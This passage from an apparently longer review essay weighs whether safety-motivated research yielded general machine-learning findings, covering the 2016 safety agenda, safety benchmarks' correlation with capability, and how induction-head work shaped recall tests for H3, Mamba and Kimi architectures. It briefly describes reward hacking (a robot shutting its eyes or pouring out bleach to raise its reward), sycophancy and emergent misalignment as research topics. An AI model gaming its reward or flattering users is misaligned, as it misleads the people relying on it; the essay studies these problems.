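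- for research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network
- for any research that looks inside a network
- for anything produced by the mechanistic interpretability community
- for interpretability research in general

They note that the third use describes who wrote a paper rather than its methods or objectives. They also quote language researchers who complained that the newer community kept reinventing existing methods. If people call a result a safety finding because a safety team produced it, a list of safety findings is partly a list of what that team happened to study.

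Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) make a similar complaint about the whole field in *Safetywashing*. They argue that work from safety teams or well-known safety researchers is labeled safety research by default, even when it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from ordinary work on making models more capable. They also point out that researchers have an incentive to describe their work as safety research when they apply for grants.

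This argument takes the people and resources for granted. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that fear of existential risk brought charity grants into interpretability, as well as people from outside machine learning. Without that fear, some of these people would have been doing something else. The motive could therefore have led to discoveries by bringing people into the field, even if they then chose their experiments out of curiosity.

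The argument from curiosity is also vague about timing. Someone would probably have demonstrated superposition eventually, but it could have taken one year or ten. Nobody can rerun the history without the safety researchers, so the best available evidence is how close other people were to each finding. They were very close on grokking. On superposition, they had the idea and the mathematics but apparently no clear demonstration. Emergent misalignment looks like the result least likely to have been found soon through ordinary practice, although one of the many developers fine-tuning models could have stumbled on it too.

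### Why a list of successes gives no success rate

Even if the safety motive mattered in every one of these cases, it might not reliably lead to important results. The list includes only results chosen because they turned out to matter, so it doesn't show how many other projects went nowhere. Six important results from 12 projects would be an impressive rate of 50%, but six from 1,200 would be a rate of 0.5%.

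A fair test needs questions that someone chose before knowing the answers. The 2016 agenda is a reasonable candidate. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems that they considered ready for experiments, using the example of an office cleaning robot:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it shuts its eyes.
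- **Scalable oversight:** people can't check every decision about what to throw away.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot tries out a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** habits learned on a factory floor do damage in an office.

The table gives a rough judgment of what each problem has produced.

| Problem | Earlier research in 2016 | Main products since |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Little | Little beyond small test environments and partly successful methods |
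| Reward hacking | Some, mostly theoretical | A general finding, the overoptimization curves |
| Scalable oversight | Fairly little | Methods, including RLHF, and benchmarks |
| Safe exploration | A large literature | Benchmarks and methods |
| Distributional shift | A large literature | Benchmarks and methods |

### How the five problems turned out

Reward hacking is the clear success. Amodei and colleagues had already named Goodhart's law as one of its causes, giving the example of a robot that is rewarded for how much bleach it uses and so pours bleach down the drain. They also suggested combining several reward functions, for instance by taking the minimum, and warned that some bad behaviour might fool all of them. Later experiments with ensembles of reward models supported both points. However, the experiment Amodei and colleagues proposed for this problem used environments in which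 an agent can tamper with its own perception to make its reward look high, whereas the overoptimization curves came from language models.

Scalable oversight contributed to the same finding indirectly. One proposal was to train a model to predict rewards from a limited number of human evaluations, and use its predictions in cases no human had evaluated. This is close to what a reward model does in RLHF. Amodei and colleagues expected progress on scalable oversight to be useful for reinforcement learning whether or not it helped with safety. RLHF is a method rather than a finding about networks, but without it Gao and colleagues would have had no such reward models to overoptimize.

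Side effects were hard even to define. Penalizing any change to the surroundings would make an agent resist changes that people make. Penalizing influence can also go wrong, depending on how influence is measured. If an agent has a button that cuts the power to a million homes, one standard measure counts the choice of whether to press it as only one bit of influence.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned side effects and several of the other problems into small test environments. Ordinary learning algorithms did well on the visible reward but failed the tests of whether they were pursuing the right objective. The designers expected this because the algorithms had no mechanism for dealing with the problem. Further methods and environments came from a line of research that includes *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). A 2021 guide, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*,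 credits one method with avoiding side effects only "to some degree". This work was useful engineering but revealed little about networks in general.

Safe exploration was arguably the most studied of the five before the agenda appeared, and distributional shift had also long been studied in statistics and machine learning. Researchers later developed benchmarks and methods for both, but it is hard to say how many of these exist because of concerns about safety.

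By this count, one of the five problems led to a general finding, or two if you include the indirect route through RLHF. Five problems are far too few to give a useful rate: even if they were a random sample of safety questions, one success would be compatible at the usual 95% level with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. They were not a random sample, since experienced researchers picked them as especially promising. There is also no comparison group. Showing that safety questions do better than others would require following up a similar list of problems that researchers chose in 2016 for other reasons.

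The agenda's omissions may be more informative than the count. None of its five problems is about reverse engineering networks, which led to the results on superposition, induction heads and grokking. Nor is any about how fine-tuning on a narrow task changes the rest of a model's behaviour, or how traits pass between models through unrelated data. Safety researchers made most of their basic discoveries on questions missing from their best-known list of problems. This suggests that the safety motive put capable people in a position to notice surprises, but it is weaker evidence that the motive helped them know in advance where to look.

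### When a safety measure tracks general ability

A question that sounds specific to safety can also turn out to be the same one everyone else is asking. Ren and colleagues looked for this in safety benchmarks. They measured the general ability of 26 chat models using the first principal component of their scores on 12 ordinary tests, such as mathematics and medical questions. This component is the single direction along which the models' scores differed most, and it captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated its rank correlation with scores on each safety benchmark, where higher always means safer. For image classifiers, they measured ability by ordinary accuracy.

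| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Robustness to difficult natural images | 97.9% |
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31.4% |
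| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −87.5% |

For comparison, ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability, so a company could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model. The results for scalable oversight and robustness matter most for the 2016 agenda, because they mean progress on some of its benchmarks may be hard to distinguish from improvement in general ability.

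Even when a benchmark's scores correlate with capability across models, a method tested on it may not be ordinary capability research. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. It depends on both accuracy and calibration, which is how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, but Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it may still isolate calibration when someone compares methods on a single model. The negative correlations also show that some safety questions are distinct from capability. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so someone who tracked only general ability would have mistaken the trend for improvement.

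The study leaves out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks, so it can't show whether the results on superposition or induction heads answered a distinct question. Ren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research and that measurement should replace it. Their correlations support measuring what a benchmark tracks but don't show that theory leads to bad experiments. Theory can also help people make sense of measurements, as when Gao and colleagues used a classification of Goodhart effects to interpret their curves.

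## What mainstream machine learning took up

A finding can answer a question nobody else was asking and still have little effect on the field. Other researchers can take it up by citing it, using it in theories of deep learning, using it to design new networks, or changing how they train leading models. Citations are the easiest of these to count but the weakest evidence of influence, because researchers often cite work they do not build on.

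### Citations

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) measured the influence of interpretability and analysis research on natural language processing. They collected every paper from two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, along with the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, for a total of 185,384. They used a classifier to sort the added papers by topic, and it was 78.1% and 87.8% accurate on two sets of papers with known topics. They also surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability or analysis.

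Most citations to interpretability and analysis papers came from outside the subfield. A random 2023 paper from the subfield had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a random machine translation paper. Mosbach and colleagues also examined 456 outside papers that were automatically labeled as drawing heavily on one of the subfield's ten most-cited papers. More than a third of the 456 proposed new methods.

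The influence is weaker among the most-cited papers outside the subfield. Of the top 50, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability or analysis research. In the survey, 72% of respondents called such research very important for work on bias and 63% for work on reasoning, but 31% thought it was not important for engineering large language models. Most agreed that without it, progress over the previous five years would have been slower but still possible. People who worked in the subfield rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did.

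These figures are only indirect evidence about safety-motivated findings. The study counts any research that aims to understand language models more deeply, whatever its motive. It leaves out the main machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), forum posts and Anthropic's own articles, where much of the safety-motivated research appeared. The citation counts could therefore understate the influence of results such as induction heads, while the good averages could come in large part from research unrelated to safety. Mosbach and colleagues do list one safety-motivated contribution, the term "residual stream" from Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework, among the metaphors that influential papers introduced.

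### Theory

Superposition and grokking now appear in general accounts of deep learning. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives one chapter to mechanistic interpretability, superposition and sparse autoencoders and another to grokking. Each chapter takes up about 15 pages of a book of more than 320, which also covers older subjects such as approximation theory and generalization bounds. The book's stated purpose is to organize existing results into one theory, so the chapters reflect Zhao's judgment that these findings belong in it, but one author's judgment does not establish that the field agrees.

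The grokking chapter also draws only partly on safety research. Besides the Fourier description of modular addition, it covers the discovery of grokking and hidden progress during training, both of which came from research without a stated safety aim.

When theorists use a finding to prove or explain something new, that is better evidence of uptake than a textbook chapter. Liu, Liu and Gore built their explanation of scaling laws on Elhage and colleagues' toy model. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky used the induction task to prove a theorem about what one-layer transformers cannot do.

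### A recall test for new architectures

The best-documented use in design began with attempts to replace attention. Attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state space model instead keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it at each token:

- x_i = A x_{i−1} + B u_i
- y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here u_i is the input at position i, x_i is the memory and y_i is the output. Such models need less compute than transformers on long texts, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at language.

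Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, tried to find out what these models were missing. They cited Olsson and colleagues' argument that induction heads account for most in-context learning, and tested state space models on two artificial tasks that require the same kind of lookup. One of them is associative recall. The model reads a string of keys and values, followed by one of the keys:

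> a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a

The right continuation is 2, because 2 followed "a" earlier in the string. The pairs change from string to string, so a model cannot store them in its weights. *H3* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2023) reports that on strings of 40 tokens, two existing state space models, S4D and GSS, scored 20.1 and 27.1, while attention scored 100. The gap was smaller on an easier test with strings of 20 tokens and a smaller vocabulary, where S4D scored 86.0 and GSS scored 78.0.

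The team concluded that a model needs to remember what came after a particular token and to compare the current token with earlier ones. They designed a layer for this, called H3, which combines two memories. In the shift memory, the matrix A moves every entry down one place at each step, so the memory holds the last few inputs. In the diagonal memory, A multiplies each entry by its own fixed number, and an entry whose number is close to 1 can last for the whole text. The layer computes three signals from each token, q, k and v, and combines them as

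q × diagonal(shift(k) × v)

To see how this solves the example, suppose that k and q are 1 for the token "a" and 0 for every other token, and that v for a number token is that number. Suppose also that the shift memory outputs the previous token's k and that the diagonal memory loses nothing.

| Position | Token | shift(k): was the previous token "a"? | Diagonal memory | q: is this token "a"? | Output |
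|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–8 | c 4 b 3 d 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | a | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

At position 2, the shift memory outputs 1, so the value 2 enters the diagonal memory. It stays there until "a" returns at position 9, when q lets it reach the output. Each of the other keys needs its own copy of this arrangement. The shift memory does the same job as the previous-token head in the induction circuit. With this layer, the score on the 40-token strings rose to 99.1.

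The change also helped with real language. Fu and colleagues trained models with about 125 million weights and measured their perplexity, which is e to the power of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Model | No attention layers | Two attention layers | All attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | | |
| GSS | 24.0 | 19.8 | |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 | |
| Transformer | | | 20.6 |

H3 came close to the transformer without any attention and beat it with two attention layers added back. Adding two attention layers also improved GSS, which wasn't designed around the recall task, and cut H3's lead over GSS from 3.0 to 0.2. A small amount of attention evidently provides most of what the H3 layer was designed to add.

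### Recall in real text

H3 scored almost perfectly on the test but did not recall as well in ordinary text. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models and separately examined tokens that complete a pair already seen in the same text, like the second "Smith" in a story that mentions Mary Smith twice. They left out pairs that were common in the training data, since a model could have memorized those. The remaining tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average performance gap between attention and the alternatives.

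On these tokens, an H3 model with 168 million weights had a perplexity of 6.75, compared with 2.16 for a transformer with 125 million. On all other tokens, the two models were almost equal, at 12.60 and 12.45. Even a model with 1.4 billion weights that was based on Hyena, a design closely related to H3, did worse on the recall tokens than a transformer with 70 million.

The artificial test had been too easy. It required recalling only one value, always at the end of the string, from a small vocabulary, whereas real text requires many lookups at different distances. Arora and colleagues created a harder version with several queries, called multi-query associative recall. They proved that H3 and similar designs need more width as the input gets longer, while attention does not. H3-like designs combine positions in a pattern fixed by the weights, but the distance between a key and its repetition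 varies from text to text. When the team added input-dependent operations to fewer than 10% of the layers, the models outperformed the transformer on their main language dataset.

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, solved the same problem by changing the memory itself. Dao had also worked on H3, and Mamba's basic block is a simplified version of H3's. They again took their intuition from artificial tasks, including one named after induction heads. Their main change lets the current token control how the memory updates. In the simplest case, the rule is

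h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t−1} + g_t x_t

where h is the memory, x_t is the input, and g_t is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from x_t. When g_t is near 0, the model skips the token and keeps its memory. When g_t is near 1, the token replaces what was there.

One task was to copy certain tokens from a sequence while ignoring filler placed randomly between them. Making the memory selective raised the accuracy of a plain state space model from 18.3% to 97.0%, and of an H3 model from 57.0% to 99.7%. On the induction task, a Mamba model trained on sequences of 256 tokens still gave perfect answers on sequences of more than a million. The distance is striking, but the model only had to remember one item. A memory of fixed size will run out of room if the model has to repeat a long enough passage, whereas attention avoids this problem by keeping every earlier token available.

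Mamba also did well on language. With 2.8 billion weights, it averaged 63.3% on a set of standard tests, compared with 61.7% for Pythia, a transformer with 6.9 billion weights trained on the same data.

### How each architecture does the lookup

These scores do not show whether the new architectures use anything like an induction head. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025; not the Arora who led *Zoology*) tested this directly in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small two-layer models on strings with 32 key-value pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192. Attention reached 100%, Based (a later design that grew out of research on recall) 99.06%, and Mamba 91.25%. H3 and Hyena failed, although H3 had nearly solved the smaller version of the task.

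To find the mechanism, the team replaced the relevant key in the string, which made the model much less likely to give the right answer. They then put back the original activation at a single position between the two layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned:

(probability after restoring − probability with the wrong key) / (original probability − probability with the wrong key)

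Suppose researchers replace the first "a" in "a 2 c 4 … a" and then restore the original activation at one position. If restoring it at "2" brings back the answer, the model had already attached the key to its value there, as an induction circuit does. If the answer returns only when they restore the activation at the final "a", the model did the whole lookup at the end.

Attention and Based used induction. Mamba, H3 and Hyena looked up the answer directly, and the best models did so in their first layer. This is expected from H3's design, since the mechanism in the table above fits inside one layer. In theory, direct lookup has less capacity than induction, which is consistent with its lower scores here.

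Mamba's success depended on a minor component, a short convolution that mixes each token with the three before it. When the convolution covered only the current token, Mamba could not learn the task. Accuracy jumped once it also covered the previous one. Access to the previous token is also essential in the induction circuit and in H3's shift memory.

Arora and colleagues also tried a version in which a key and its value could be several tokens apart, as in "John had chicken and Mary had pork", where the model must connect John with chicken. Each architecture used broadly the same mechanism as before, and in one setting Mamba beat attention by 92.19% to 80.94%, so induction is not the only good solution. The experiments used small models on artificial tasks, and large language models with the same architectures could behave differently.

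### Do the gains survive at scale?

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has since built a very large model using a design that had been tested on recall. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced a layer called Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, which uses a fixed-size memory instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Before training it on language at scale, they compared it with rival designs on three artificial tasks, including multi-query associative recall. Their layer was the most accurate on all three, while Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, failed them in this set-up.

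The finished model combines three of these layers with each layer of full attention, because retrieval from long contexts remains the main weakness of a fixed-size memory. Zhang and colleagues tested this choice by training versions with different mixtures:

| Version | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Three linear layers per full-attention layer | 5.65 |
| The same without the short convolution | 5.70 |
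| Seven linear layers per full-attention layer | 5.70 |
| Fifteen linear layers per full-attention layer | 5.82 |
| Full attention only | 5.77 |

The short convolution helps slightly and requires little computation. Raschka explains that the computation grows only linearly with the length of the text, and that the convolution handles local mixing while attention handles broader retrieval. With a context of a million tokens, the combined model generates text up to six times as fast as one with full attention.

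In July 2026, Kimi announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-weight model built on the same layer. Its developers ranked it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ahead of the other models they tested. According to SemiAnalysis, it has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of full attention. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes two common ways that recent frontier models supplement linear attention, either with a small number of full-attention layers or with layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens.

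Researchers are also studying how these mixtures work internally. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that, in the models it examined, the linear layers determined what to look for and built the query, and the full-attention layers did the lookup. This interpretability work explains a design that engineers had already chosen.

### The dispute over credit

After H3 appeared, AI safety researchers debated on internet forums whether their field was making AI more capable. Some saw H3 as the first real example of a danger they had discussed only in theory. They thought that any explanation of how models work can help people build stronger ones, and that capability research will usually benefit first because far more people work on it than on alignment. One proposal was to focus on questions that matter mainly for safety, such as what values a model has, instead of trying to understand transformers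 in general.

Others thought interpretability deserved little of the credit. They argued that even if an interpretability paper had inspired the engineers who improved state space models, they could have made the same improvements without knowing about induction heads. They also pointed out that earlier advances credited to interpretability had not lasted in the best models, where extra computing power tends to make clever structure unnecessary. Some added that the benefits of an open research field outweigh a small risk of speeding up progress in AI capabilities.

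The history of the recall task supports the sceptics on the question of credit. Fu and colleagues took associative recall from a 2016 paper on neural network memory, and Arora and colleagues trace the idea to research from 1969 and 1982. Gu and Dao named a task after induction heads but did not use Olsson and colleagues' measurements. Kimi Delta Attention builds on linear attention and an older learning rule, not on H3, and its developers used the recall task to test it.

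Interpretability did give researchers a reason to take that test seriously. Most artificial tasks in machine learning reveal little about language, but Olsson and colleagues had tied this kind of lookup to in-context learning in real language models. The designers of both H3 and Mamba cited that link as a reason for testing it. *Zoology* then confirmed with ordinary text that recall explained most of the gap. Interpretability therefore influenced design, but probably only modestly, since people could have found the same weakness by comparing the errors of the two kinds of model, without studying attention heads.

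The sceptics' point about scale has held up less well. After Mamba's release, one of them wrote that the argument that there would be no effect on frontier models now seemed much weaker. Kimi K3 weakens it further, because its main layer passed a recall test and still worked at 2.8 trillion weights. But the model still needs full attention in about a quarter of its layers, so designers have not fully solved the problem H3 was meant to address.

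### Training practice

Changes in training are much harder to trace from outside than changes in architecture. A company can change its training procedure without describing it, or describe the change without naming the research behind it. Kimi, for example, reports that K3 turns computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as the previous generation. It attributes this to the new architecture and better training and data recipes, but does not break the figure down, so the announcement does not show how much each idea contributed.

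It is also hard to tell whether the overoptimization laws influenced practice. Developers already used KL penalties when Gao and colleagues measured their effect, so the continued use of these penalties does not show that the laws changed anything. Evidence of influence would be a laboratory that used the fitted curves to choose a stopping point, the size of a reward model or the number of comparisons to collect.

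For emergent misalignment and related effects, researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have run experiments on their own companies' models. The results suggest specific changes, such as rewording training prompts, taking the answers from a different source or monitoring a persona feature during fine-tuning. These experiments are closer to practice than a citation or a textbook chapter, but they do not by themselves show that a laboratory has changed its standard procedure.

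### Understanding models and building them

Some respondents to Mosbach and colleagues' survey thought that good language models need only scale and performance, and that interpretability matters for understanding models, not for building them. This view fits the work on superposition and grokking fairly well. Sparse autoencoders are mainly tools for examining or steering an existing model, and knowing how a small network adds numbers modulo 113 does not show how to train a better language model.

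It fits less well with the recall research, which influenced what designers tested and probably what they built. It also leaves out changes that would not show up as better performance. A laboratory that stops optimizing earlier, or rewrites its fine-tuning data to keep a model from picking up a harmful persona, may get a safer model with the same test scores. The survey was unlikely to detect such an effect because only one respondent was an industry practitioner who was not also a researcher.

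Several respondents disagreed that research has to improve models to count as useful. They valued interpretability as science in its own right, and one objected that the field's idea of usefulness had come from outside pressures on AI research.
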